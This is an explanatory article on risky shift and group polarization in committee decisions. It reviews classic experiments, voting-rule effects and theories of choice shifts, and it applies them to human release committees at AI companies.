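# Risky shift, groupthink and risk acceptance in committee decisions

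## What it means for a committee to accept more risk than its members

Committees make many decisions that involve risk. Panels of experts vote on new drugs, credit committees approve loans, review boards clear rockets for launch, and groups of executives and advisers now decide whether an AI company may release a new model. Psychologists gave the name "risky shift" to the finding that people who discuss a matter and decide together sometimes accept more risk than they would alone. As Eliaz, Ray and Razin recount in *Choice Shifts in Groups*, scholars generally believed that groups favoured compromise and caution until 1961, when James Stoner, a student at MIT, reported groups that chose more boldly than their members. Later experiments also found shifts toward caution. These results raise the questions of when groups shift in each direction and what baseline the shift should be measured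 against.

To show that a committee took more risk than its members wanted, one would have to know what each member would have chosen alone, what the committee chose, and how it got from one to the other. Two news reports on AI companies, where the question has become pressing, lack this information. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models were safe to release to the public. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first. Six days later, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep pace.

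### A threshold for saying yes

Researchers usually measure people's appetite for risk by the lowest chance of success they demand before saying yes. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes one of Stoner's problems, in which someone with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future. Respondents gave the lowest probability of the company proving financially sound that would justify the move. A lower answer means accepting more risk, so someone who answers 50 per cent is bolder than someone who answers 90.

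Economists use much the same idea. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) mentions an evaluator who sees a noisy signal of a project's worth and approves the project if the signal exceeds a personal cut-off. An evaluator who raises the cut-off approves fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

Elementary decision theory gives a first answer to where the threshold should lie. Suppose success brings a gain G, failure brings a loss L, and refusal brings neither. If p is the chance of success, approval has a positive expected value when pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L/(L + G). The threshold is therefore 50 per cent if the loss is as large as the gain, and 75 per cent if it is three times as large. Two members who read the evidence identically may still vote differently because they weigh the loss differently.

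AI companies have begun to describe release decisions in terms of risk acceptance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination". OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, compares the model with a set of capability tiers, adds safety margins and makes a "holistic judgment". The harms it considers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Success here means that no such incident happens, so the required probability of success has to be far closer to 100 per cent than the job-changer's. At that end of the scale, a group that lowers its requirement from 99.9 per cent to 99 has moved by less than one percentage point but accepted ten times the chance of disaster. Because OpenAI's test relies on tiers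 and judgment rather than a single stated probability, outsiders have no figure to compare with what individual members would have required.

### Five members and one decision

Suppose that the five members of a committee require at least a 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent chance of success, respectively, before they accept a risk, and that all five agree from the evidence that the chance is 75 per cent. Deciding alone, three would accept the risk and two would reject it. Whether the committee accepts it depends on its decision rule.

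| Votes needed to approve | Chance of success the committee in effect demands | Decision when the evidence says 75 |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 50 per cent | Approve |
| Three of five (majority) | 70 per cent | Approve |
| Four of five | 80 per cent | Refuse |
| Five of five (unanimity) | 90 per cent | Refuse |

The members' views are the same in every row. The average member and the median (middle) member both require 70 per cent, so a committee that acts on any single approval is 20 points bolder than its typical member, and one that needs unanimity is 20 points more cautious. A gap that comes from the decision rule alone is called an *aggregation effect*.

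Majority rule leaves no gap here only because the five numbers are evenly spread. Suppose a committee's members demand 50, 50, 50, 80 and 95. The average is 65, but the median is 50, so a majority will approve anything with at least an even chance. Anyone who compares the committee with its members' average will find it 15 points too bold and may look for a psychological cause that does not exist. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009), in *Group versus individual decision-making*, argue that most of the literature is open to this mistake because it compares average group decisions with average individual ones. In one of their experiments, groups of five discussed how much of a gift to return. The groups appeared to shift toward selfishness when compared with their members' mean choice, but the shift almost disappeared when the median was the baseline. Discussion did give influence to the member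 one place from the median on the selfish side. But they conclude that one can only judge whether a group has shifted at all relative to some theory of how groups decide.

After an hour's discussion, the first committee agrees to act on anything with at least a 60 per cent chance of success. Beforehand, its members' average and median thresholds were both 70 per cent. The difference between a group's decision and the average (or median) of its members' earlier private choices is a *choice shift*. A shift toward more risk, as here, is a *risky shift*, and one toward caution is a *cautious shift*. Majority voting on the members' original views would have produced a threshold of 70, so the voting rule cannot explain the ten-point difference. Discussion has changed what some members think, or what they are willing to say, and the gap is a *deliberation effect*. If the evidence put the chance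 of success at 75 per cent, the minutes would not show the shift, because the committee would approve with either threshold. The shift changes the outcome only when the evidence puts the chance between 60 and 70 per cent.

Discussion can also change members' estimates of the chance of success. If each member arrives with a different reassuring test result, the group may pool them and put the chance at 85 percent. The member who demands 80 percent then votes yes, and a three-to-two majority becomes four to one, although nobody has become more willing to take a risk. Eliaz and colleagues distinguish between combining what members know and combining what they want, and their theory covers only the second. Comparing the votes before and after a meeting cannot separate the effects of the two.

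A third kind of gap exists before the committee meets. If two members who demand 55 and 65 per cent replaced those who demand 80 and 90, the committee would approve at 75 per cent under every rule in the table, including unanimity. Each member would also have approved alone, so the committee would not have shifted from its members' views. It would be bolder than the earlier committee because of who is on it. When a committee differs from the people outside it for this reason, the gap is a *selection effect*. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points to a possible source of one at OpenAI. In September 2026, all but one of the directors of the nonprofit that oversees the company also sat on the company's own board. That overlap is a reason to ask whether the directors are bolder than outsiders would be, but it does not prove that they are. The fears that Mills reported among employees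 may also reflect a selection effect, since executives and safety researchers can disagree about release without any meeting having changed an executive's mind.

### Choice shift and group polarization

Much of the research concerns the members' opinions more than the decision. The *initial lean* is the side of the neutral point on which the members' average view lies before discussion. *Group polarization* is the movement of that average, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. The initial lean helps predict this movement. According to the review *Making better decisions in groups*, groups often amplify whatever most members preferred at the start, whether risk or caution.

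Definitions of group polarization vary in strictness. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) counts only groups whose members all begin on the same side of neutral. This matters because Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, concluded from a review of experiments that averages move away from neutral mainly in groups that start out divided, as a minority comes over to the majority. If four people are at +2 and one is at −3 on a scale from −5 to +5, their average is +1. If the dissenter joins the rest, the average rises to +2, although nobody holds a more extreme view than the majority did at the start. In everyday usage, "polarization" commonly means that people split into opposing camps, and *Knowledge through social networks* warns that this sense and the psychologists' sense often conflict.

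A choice shift, by contrast, concerns the group's decision. Hinsz and Davis, in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, place polarization at the individual level and choice shift at the group level, and Sunstein similarly distinguishes the movement of groups from the movement of private judgments. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), however, define a choice shift by the members' average attitude in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*.

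Choice shift and polarization can each occur without the other. If the neutral point is 50 per cent, the demand of someone for whom the loss and the gain are equal, the committee that moved from 70 to 60 began on the cautious side. If its members' private views also came down to an average of 60, they moved back toward neutral, and the result is a risky shift without polarization. The index used in *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, an experiment on the disposal of soil removed in Fukushima, would be negative for such a group, indicating moderation, because it is positive only when the average moves further from neutral. If five people mildly favour approving a loan and all favour it strongly after an hour's discussion, they have polarized, but there is no choice shift because the vote would have been five to nil both before and after the meeting.

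### Riskier is not the same as worse

A committee can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* accepts something it should have rejected, and a *false rejection* rejects something it should have accepted. Sah and Stiglitz call the false rejection a Type I error and the false approval a Type II error, but statisticians who test drugs usually number them the other way round, so the plain names are clearer. In a committee of fixed size, requiring more yes votes reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Their earlier paper *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares an organisation in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must, and finds that each can outperform the other, depending on the circumstances.

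Whether a shift toward risk is a mistake also depends on the stakes. Suppose the evidence in the five-member case puts the chance of success at 65 per cent, so that lowering the required chance from 70 to 60 per cent turns a refusal into an approval. If the loss from failure would be one and a half times the gain from success, the right threshold is 60 per cent, so the members had been too cautious and the discussion corrected them. If the loss would be four times the gain, the right threshold is 80 per cent, so the members were already too bold and the discussion moved them further from it. A bad outcome doesn't show that the shift was a mistake, since even a well-judged approval at 75 per cent fails one time in four.

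Sunstein questions why discussion should improve a group's decisions when it pushes the group further in the direction it already leaned. This doubt applies to cautious groups as much as to bold ones. A group that starts out too cautious and becomes more so will make false rejections, which are harder to notice than false acceptances. For example, there is no scandal when a useful drug never reaches patients.

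Refusing to release a model may also be dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased OpenAI models were behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A committee that votes only on release has no say over the risk from models kept internal, however cautious its members are.

### Bodies that advise, decide or veto

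The word "committee" covers groups with very different powers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, last revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group's advice can be a yes, a no, or a request for further tests or stronger protections. According to Not For Private Gain, the board committee can also halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay.

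With the evidence back at 75 per cent, the outcome depends on which of these positions the original five members hold. As advisers, they report a three-to-two vote in favour to a chief executive. An executive who demands 60 per cent goes ahead, and one who demands 80 per cent may well decline. Any effect of discussion on the five then matters only as far as the executive listens to them. If the five decide by majority rule, they approve the release. If they hold a veto that takes three votes to use, the two objectors fall short and the release proceeds. If each member holds a veto, either objector can stop it.

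Veto holders can turn a yes into a no, which may prevent a false approval or cause a false rejection, but they cannot rescue a good project that an over-cautious executive has already turned down. A risky shift among them is also hard to detect from outside, because its only effect is that they don't raise an objection they would otherwise have raised.

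## The risky shift and the experiments that qualified it

In the laboratory, researchers can ask the members of a group what they would choose alone before the group meets. Stoner (1961) did this in his master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. He took his questions from the Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire, which the psychologists Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan had devised in 1959 to measure how much risk individuals would take. Most later experiments also used the questionnaire, so its peculiarities affected much of what psychologists came to believe about groups and risk.

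### The Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire

Each of the questionnaire's 12 items describes a person who must choose between a safe course of action and a riskier one that would turn out better if it succeeded. In one item, Mr A, an electrical engineer who is married with one child, has worked for a large electronics corporation since he left college five years ago. He has a job for life with a modest but adequate salary and a good pension, though his pay is unlikely to rise much before he retires. At a convention, a small new company offers him a job that would pay more from the start and might give him a share in the ownership if the company survived competition from larger firms.

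Respondents imagine they are advising Mr A. They tick the lowest chance of success they would accept: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10. Those who would advise against the risk whatever the odds tick a last box, which counts as 10 in 10.

The stakes in the other items vary widely. *Information and Interaction in Group Risk Taking* (St. Jean, 1970) reproduces one in which a low-ranked chess player could try a deceptive move against the tournament favourite, but will almost certainly lose the game if it fails. In the sample item from UBC Sauder's *Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire (CDQ)*, a man with a severe heart ailment can either change many of his strongest habits or have an operation that might kill him.

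Researchers score the questionnaire by adding up the 12 answers, so a lost chess game and a death on the operating table count equally. Totals run from 12, the boldest, to 120. Someone who demands a 5 in 10 chance of success every time scores 60. Researchers then compare the group's total with the average of its members' earlier totals.

### Stoner's result and its first repetition

Stoner's participants were male graduate students of industrial management. They filled in the questionnaire alone, then discussed each item in groups until they agreed on an answer. The groups' answers were significantly riskier than the average of their members' individual answers.

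One objection was that future executives might have shifted toward risk because they reminded one another that businessmen are supposed to take risks. Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, therefore repeated the experiment with liberal arts undergraduates in all-male or all-female groups. They chose students who did not know each other, so that nobody would defer to a bold member whom the group already respected. Both the men's and the women's groups shifted toward risk.

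Members also answered again in private after the discussion. Their private answers had shifted toward risk as much as the group decisions had, and the shift remained two to six weeks later. A decision rule alone would not have changed the private answers. Members might still have adopted the agreed answer out of convenience or loyalty, but later researchers found that individuals changed their answers even after discussions that did not have to end in agreement. Deliberation therefore caused at least part of the shift.

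The shift was small, but researchers found it again among people of various ages and occupations in a dozen countries. The claim that groups take more risks than individuals began to look like a general law.

### Items that moved groups toward caution

Groups moved toward risk on most of the questionnaire's items but tended toward caution on a few, and psychologists soon learned to write items that produced cautious shifts. Stoner himself wrote some and reported the results in a 1968 paper, *Risky and cautious shifts in group decisions*.

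Two dilemmas from the psychologist David Myers illustrate the difference. Helen earns a comfortable living from cheap westerns and is thinking of writing a serious novel, which might make her name or waste a great deal of her time. Roger has two school-age children, a secure but badly paid job and no savings, and is considering selling his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company. Groups become bolder when they discuss Helen and more cautious when they discuss Roger. Before any discussion, most people would already advise Helen to take a bigger risk than Roger, and discussion widens the gap.

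The direction of the shift in the total score therefore depends on which stories the questionnaire includes. Suppose that groups lower their answers by one point on each of eight items and raise them by one point on each of the other four. The total falls by four points, and the researcher reports a risky shift. If four items were of the first kind and eight of the second, the same groups would produce a cautious shift of the same size. Wallach and Kogan had not chosen their stories as a fair sample of the decisions that groups face.

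But cautious shifts seem to have been harder to produce. In *Individual Shifts and the Group Shift Phenomenon*, Fischer and Burdeny gave caution-oriented items to nine types of three-man group, which differed in composition, and only one type shifted significantly toward caution.

The answer boxes caused a further problem. Suppose five members answer 5, 5, 7, 7 and 7. Their average is 6.2, but the group must tick either 5, which looks like a risky shift, or 7, which looks like a cautious one. Belovicz and Finch (1971), in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon*, replaced the boxes with a continuous scale and used different statistical tests. The conventional analysis had given them the usual risky shift, but with the new scale and tests they no longer found that groups accepted significantly more risk than their average member. They concluded that the phenomenon might be limited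 to people answering this one questionnaire. That goes further than their result allows, because not finding a significant difference does not show that there is none, and other researchers had found risky shifts without the questionnaire.

Their complaint that the evidence was narrow was harder to answer. Dorwin Cartwright, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, made the same complaint that year in an assessment of the research that had used choice dilemmas, criticising the field for relying so heavily on a single instrument. Researchers had spent a decade explaining why groups take more risks, but they had mostly observed how groups answer 12 questions about imaginary people.

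### Other tasks and real consequences

A few researchers had already tried other tasks. St. Jean describes four experiments that he considered strong support for a shift toward risk outside the questionnaire's hypothetical dilemmas.

In *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (1964), Wallach, Kogan and Bem had male students choose how difficult a problem they would try to solve for money, with harder problems paying more. Groups that discussed the choice picked harder problems than their members had picked on average. In the same researchers' *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences* (1965), participants chose among unpleasant odours that might have painful side effects. Riskier odours paid more, but only if the participant escaped the side effects. Groups again chose more risk, and members kept to the bolder choice when they answered privately afterwards.

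In the third experiment, Dean Pruitt and Allan Teger had people choose bets alone and then in groups, and played one of the bets on a roulette wheel. The groups chose riskier bets. In the fourth, Sheldon Siegel and Robert Zajonc studied teams of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a social worker who already worked together. The teams considered six items from the questionnaire and six dilemmas like those they met in their mental-health work, and they shifted toward risk just as much on the clinical dilemmas as on the others. This experiment is the most relevant of the four to expert committees, although the clinical cases were hypothetical. In the 1970s, Jim Blascovich and colleagues similarly found that blackjack players bet more in groups than alone.

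A year before Stoner's thesis, Hunt and Rowe had found little or no difference between the investment decisions of groups and individuals. Wallach and colleagues discounted the study because the groups had talked for only 15 minutes and could see one another. St. Jean points out that later experiments produced the usual shifts with much shorter discussions, and with groups that could see each other. If those conditions do not prevent a shift, they are a poor reason to dismiss Hunt and Rowe's study.

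Runyan, in *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, asked groups to agree on a suitable gamble that involved an outside person. Whether that person was real or imaginary did not affect the level of risk, which Runyan took as some reassurance about hypothetical dilemmas. Groups of friends chose more risk than groups of strangers, and groups whose decision was only advisory chose more than groups whose decision was binding. Because these comparisons are between groups, they do not show that any group took more risk than its members would have taken individually. They do suggest that a group's formal powers can affect how much risk it accepts.

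### A gamble in which the odds changed the direction

In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues (1969) had 84 male undergraduates predict, 360 times, which of two lights would come on. In one version, the first light came on 60 per cent of the time and paid 1 cent for a correct prediction, while the second came on 40 per cent of the time and paid 1.5 cents. In the other version, the lights came on 80 and 20 per cent of the time and paid 0.75 and 3 cents. In both versions, either prediction was worth 0.6 cents on average, so anyone who bet on the rarer light was accepting more risk for the same expected return.

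Everyone worked alone for the first 180 trials. Some then continued alone, while others formed groups of three that had to agree on each prediction. At odds of 60 to 40, the groups became more cautious, betting on the rarer light 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent when the same people had worked alone. At odds of 80 to 20, the groups took more risk, betting on the rarer light 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent in their members' last 90 solo trials. However, the rise over the full sessions fell just short of statistical significance.

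The cautious shift may be partly due to chance. In their last 90 solo trials, the men who went on to form groups at 60 to 40 had bet on the rarer light 51.3 per cent of the time, against 39.7 per cent for those who carried on alone, so the groups started with bolder members. But an earlier experiment by Zajonc and mostly the same colleagues had also found a cautious shift at these odds. Pruitt and Teger had objected that groups in that experiment had only 20 seconds to discuss each choice. Zajonc and colleagues replied that the groups also had three minutes before every block of 30 trials, which was ample time to agree on a plan.

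The change of direction surprised the researchers. They had assumed that people care more about being right when they are in a group, which would push groups toward the light that comes on more often, especially at 80 to 20. When the opposite happened, they proposed a model in which nobody's appetite for risk changes.

The model uses the odds and payoffs to predict that a person working alone at 60 to 40 will bet on the rarer light 44.8 per cent of the time. If three such people vote independently and the majority wins, the group bets on the rarer light when at least two of them favour it. The probability of that is 3 × 0.448² × 0.552 + 0.448³, or 42.2 per cent. This aggregation effect makes the group more cautious than its members, because majority rule exaggerates whichever choice individuals make more than half the time.

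At 80 to 20, the model predicts that individuals will take the risky option 29.6 per cent of the time. Simple majority rule would lower this to about 21 per cent for groups, but the real groups had moved towards the risky option. When only one of the three members favours the rarer light, that member expects to win 3 cents, while the other two together expect 1.5. The lone member has good reason to hold out, so Zajonc and colleagues assumed that such groups take turns and follow the lone member one time in three. This assumption raises the prediction to 35.8 per cent, close to the observed 37.7. Since they chose it after seeing which way the groups had moved, the close fit is only weak support for it.

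Better evidence comes from another experiment, with odds of roughly 67 to 33, in which the researchers imposed majority rule. Members stated their preferences openly on each trial, and the majority's preference became the group's choice. Individual members' preference for the rarer light barely changed, from 41.7 per cent of the time before they joined a group to 41.4 per cent afterwards. The groups chose it only 38.8 per cent of the time, a cautious shift that majority rule alone can explain.

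The private answers in the 1962 study had moved with the group's, and here they did not. Both kinds of gap are therefore real.

### From risk to attitudes

By the end of the 1960s some psychologists suspected that discussion strengthens whatever view participants already hold, on any subject. This would explain why groups became bolder about Helen and more cautious about Roger. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni tested the idea in 1969 with questions that had nothing to do with risk. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, their participants were 140 male secondary school students. The French students rated statements about President de Gaulle, whom they mildly approved of, and about Americans, whom they mildly disliked. They then discussed the statements in groups until they agreed on a rating.

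In 1970, Myers and George Bishop sorted American high school students by racial prejudice and had like-minded groups discuss questions such as whether property rights should take precedence over open housing. The groups did not have to reach agreement. Some students answered twice without any discussion, and their answers did not shift.

In 1971 Colin Fraser, Celia Gouge and Michael Billig applied the new idea to risk again. The original questionnaire has no obvious neutral answer, because demanding a 5 in 10 chance of success may be bold for a heart operation and timid for a game of chess. The three researchers therefore asked people how strongly they would recommend the risky or the cautious course on a seven-point scale, which has a true midpoint. Lamm and colleagues collected the averages from these experiments.

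| Subject of discussion | Scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 |
| Race relations, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 |
| Dilemmas on which people leaned toward risk | 1 (risky) to 7 (cautious) | 2.42 | 1.67 |
| Dilemmas on which people leaned toward caution | 1 (risky) to 7 (cautious) | 5.27 | 5.45 |

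Every average moved away from the middle of its scale. The more prejudiced groups in Myers and Bishop's experiment also became more prejudiced, ending at −3.01. Most of the changes were modest, and none turned a mild opinion into an extreme one. But the changes persisted when Moscovici and Zavalloni, and later Fraser's team, asked participants for a private answer after the group had agreed.

Moscovici and Zavalloni found much the same thing when students judged how favourable a statement about de Gaulle was, without saying whether they agreed with it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating after discussion rose from 5.53 to 5.91 for favourable statements and fell from 2.25 to 1.88 for unfavourable ones. Discussion had made the students' readings of a text more extreme, as well as their feelings about a politician. A committee that discusses an ambiguous report could likewise end up surer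 of what the report shows than any member was at first.

In 1976 Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed this work in *Psychological Bulletin* under the name "group polarization". According to EBSCO's *Group Polarization*, they concluded that only a group's average opinion moves reliably, so individual members may not move or may move the other way. On this account, the risky shift is group polarization among people who already leaned toward risk. Psychologists disagreed about why discussion has this effect.

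Polarization does not explain everything in the table. Fraser's groups moved by 0.75 points on the dilemmas where they leaned toward risk, but by only 0.18 where they leaned toward caution, and only the first change was statistically significant. The cautious items began slightly closer to the midpoint, which might explain a somewhat smaller movement, but hardly one a quarter of the size. Fischer and Burdeny also had trouble producing cautious shifts. Groups may have some tendency toward risk in addition to their tendency to exaggerate their members' initial leanings.

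### Pooling the experiments

Anat BarNir's 1998 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of multiple studies to examine whether characteristics of the group and the issue predict choice shifts. It covered group decisions on life dilemmas, so it does not show whether the findings extend to other kinds of decision.

Dodoiu, Leenders and van Dijk (2016), in *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, combined 126 measurements of the difference between groups and individuals, taken from 33 articles, and found an overall tendency toward risk. Four conditions affected whether a shift occurred: how much members learned about one another's preferences, the culture where the study took place, how much the decision affected the people making it, and whether the task was oriented toward risk or caution. The work appeared as a conference abstract, and no full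 paper seems to have followed. The abstract does not give the size of the overall tendency or the direction of the first three conditions' effects.

An overall average of this kind also depends on the mix of items studied. If researchers have more often used tasks on which people lean toward risk, the average will come out risky even if groups only exaggerate their members' initial leanings. The experiments of the 1960s and 1970s also predate preregistration, the practice of publishing a study's hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, so there is no way to know how many weak or contrary results went unpublished. A preregistered repetition of Stoner's experiment could address both problems if it included equal numbers of risky and cautious items, scored each item separately, and compared the groups with their median member as well as with the average.

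## Why discussion moves groups toward risk or toward caution

Psychologists and economists have offered at least seven explanations of choice shifts, which differ on what group members must exchange for a shift to occur. Members may need to hear new arguments, or only to learn what the others think. They may need no exchange at all if the shift is only an effect of how individual preferences are combined into a group decision. Researchers have tested the explanations by allowing one kind of exchange and preventing others.

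### Shared blame and diluted votes

Wallach, Kogan and Bem attributed the early risky shifts to *diffusion of responsibility*. Someone who decides alone to recommend a dangerous operation bears the guilt if the patient dies. A member of a panel of five shares that guilt with four others, and so fears failure less and accepts worse odds.

Shared blame can only make people bolder, and Jagau and Offerman (2018), in *Defaults, normative anchors, and the occurrence of risky and cautious shifts*, point out that psychologists came to doubt the theory because cautious shifts kept turning up. Its defenders have to explain why responsibility spreads when a group discusses Helen's novel but not when it discusses Roger's life insurance. An experiment that Wallach and Kogan published in 1965 also seemed to count against the theory. Groups that talked without having to agree became riskier, but groups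 that had to agree by written ballot, without talking, did not. Wallach and Kogan replied that talking creates emotional bonds, which let people feel less alone with a failure. That might reconcile the theory with their own result, but it doesn't explain the cautious shifts.

Eliaz and colleagues built a model in which groups can shift toward either risk or caution. Members vote without knowing whether their vote will be decisive. Each member faces two probabilities: *a*, the chance that their vote is decisive, and *b*, the chance that the group chooses the safe option if it is not. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, *b* should not affect how a member votes, because a vote that isn't decisive changes nothing. Eliaz and colleagues assume instead that people give extra weight to the worst outcomes and especially value being certain to avoid them.

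An example from Jagau and Offerman illustrates the effect. A member can choose between 5 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of 20. This member squares the chance of winning, so 50 per cent counts as 25 per cent and the gamble is worth 20 × 0.25 = 5. Alone, the member is indifferent between the two options. In the group, the member's vote has a 40 per cent chance of counting.

| What the group does if the vote does not count | Value of voting for the gamble | Value of voting for the sure 5 |
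|---|---|---|
| Plays safe | 3.8 | 5 |
| Gambles | 5 | 3.8 |

If the group will otherwise play safe, a safe vote guarantees 5. A vote for the gamble leaves a 20 per cent chance of 20, a 60 per cent chance of 5 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The chance of getting at least 5 counts as 0.8², or 0.64, and the chance of the further 15 counts as 0.2², or 0.04, so the vote is worth 5 × 0.64 + 15 × 0.04 = 3.8. This is less than 5, so the member votes for safety. If the group will otherwise gamble, even a safe vote leaves a 30 per cent chance of nothing. It no longer guarantees 5, and the member votes for the gamble.

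Many people show the same taste for certainty outside groups. In the Allais paradox, they prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing and a 10 per cent chance of five million, but they choose the bigger prize when both options carry a large chance of nothing. Eliaz and colleagues proved that, within the family of preferences they study, a person shows this paradox if and only if that person also shows the pattern of choice shifts they describe.

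The theory therefore predicts that members will shift toward whatever the group does by default. Jagau and Offerman tested this with 280 people in Amsterdam. Participants first chatted online in groups of five, then each made six choices between a sure amount and a gamble, such as 8 euros or a 60 per cent chance of 16 euros. Afterwards they faced the same options under group conditions, without discussing them. In the version most favourable to the theory, 55 participants learned which option they would, whatever they chose, have a 60 per cent chance of getting. They switched toward that default in 26.6 per cent of the cases where they could, and away from it in 24.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Switches to the gamble were somewhat more common when the gamble was the default, but switches to the sure amount did not depend on the default.

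Jagau and Offerman also describe an unpublished experiment by Gurdal and Miller in which the group took the risk unless everyone voted against it. The theory predicts a risky shift under that rule, but participants became more cautious. A theory about votes also cannot easily explain why the students in the 1962 experiment still gave bolder answers in private weeks later, when there was no group vote to reduce the influence of their own answers.

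### Arguments that some members had not heard

In the 1970s Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed that discussion shifts people's views by spreading arguments. Any dilemma has a pool of reasons for and against the risk, and each person knows only some of them and bases an initial view on those. During the discussion people hear new arguments and move in the direction those arguments favour.

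Consider two groups of three people. Arguments A to F favour taking a risk, arguments X, Y and Z oppose it, and all nine are equally strong.

| | Arguments known in group 1 | Arguments known in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First member | A, B and X | A, B and X |
| Second member | C, D and X | A, B and Y |
| Third member | E, F and X | A, B and Z |
| Everyone after discussion | A, B, C, D, E, F and X | A, B, X, Y and Z |

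All six people begin with two arguments for the risk and one against, so they would give the same answer to a questionnaire. Group 1 ends with six arguments for the risk and one against, and becomes bolder. Group 2 ends with two for and three against, and becomes more cautious, although every member had leaned toward the risk. On this theory, the initial lean usually predicts the direction of the shift only because, when most of the available arguments favour the risk, people tend both to lean toward it beforehand and to hear mostly new arguments for it in discussion.

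Repeating familiar arguments can make people more extreme, although the theory also implies that people who already know every argument should not move. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others discuss it. Members who expressed their view repeatedly became more extreme, particularly in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. People learn nothing new by repeating their own points, so new arguments cannot be the whole explanation.

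### Learning where the others stand

The social psychologist Roger Brown suggested in 1965 that people admire boldness in some situations and caution in others, and like to think they have a little more of the admired quality than their peers. They can keep believing this while they fill in a questionnaire alone. Once they hear that the others are just as bold, they have to take a bolder position to stay ahead. Psychologists call this explanation *social comparison*, or "risk as a value" when the admired quality is boldness.

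People tend to underestimate how far their peers share their leaning toward risk or caution. In *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*, Myers, Wong and Murdoch gave 138 students three dilemmas on which groups usually become bolder and three on which they usually become more cautious. On the bold items, the students required about a 3.4 in 10 chance of success before accepting the risk and guessed that other students would require about 4.5. On the cautious items, they required about 7.2 and guessed that others would require 6.8.

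The researchers then divided the students into three conditions, with ten groups in each. Some groups announced their answers in turn without discussing them. Others argued about each dilemma for three minutes but could not reveal their answers. The rest did both. Everyone then answered again individually. The table gives the average movement, in points out of 10, in the direction groups usually take on each kind of item.

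| What the groups did | Bold items | Cautious items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced answers only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Discussed arguments only | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

All three totals were statistically significant, but the differences between them were not. Hearing only the arguments, or only one another's answers, could therefore shift people's positions. The experiment had too few groups to establish which had the larger effect.

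The separation was also imperfect. Students who discussed only the arguments could still voice general feelings about what the person in the dilemma should do. When they later guessed one another's original answers, their average error was 2.1 points, hardly better than the 2.4 points the researchers calculated for guesses meant for someone else. Yet they had correctly concluded that their peers were bolder on the bold items than they had supposed, so they may have compared themselves with one another to some extent. If Brown were right, the students who believed they were furthest ahead of their peers should also have moved the most, but once Myers and colleagues allowed for where each student started, that belief had almost no connection with how far the student moved.

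Burnstein and Vinokur offered an explanation for why people shift after merely learning what others chose. Someone who learns that others chose differently may wonder why, and so think of arguments they hadn't considered. In a 1975 experiment, Burnstein and Vinokur showed people other participants' answers to a dilemma, then asked some to write down arguments about that dilemma and others to write about a different one. Only those who had the chance to think about the original dilemma shifted.

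Baron and Roper replied in 1976 with an experiment based on an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. The researchers told participants that seeing a lot of movement was a sign of intelligence, then asked them to estimate how far the light had moved. People who heard one another's estimates gave larger ones than people who answered in private. Arguments are unlikely to explain the difference, because the task left little to argue about.

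Another test used groups split into two camps. As Vinokur and Burnstein read social comparison theory, it predicts that discussion will drive the camps further apart, whereas an exchange of arguments should bring them together. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 students in which the camps moved sharply together. The groups' overall averages also became more extreme, but by much less. The camps converged less on popular topics, as one would expect if people had already heard most of the arguments. But a wish to agree would also bring the camps together, so the result is better evidence against this version of social comparison than for persuasive arguments.

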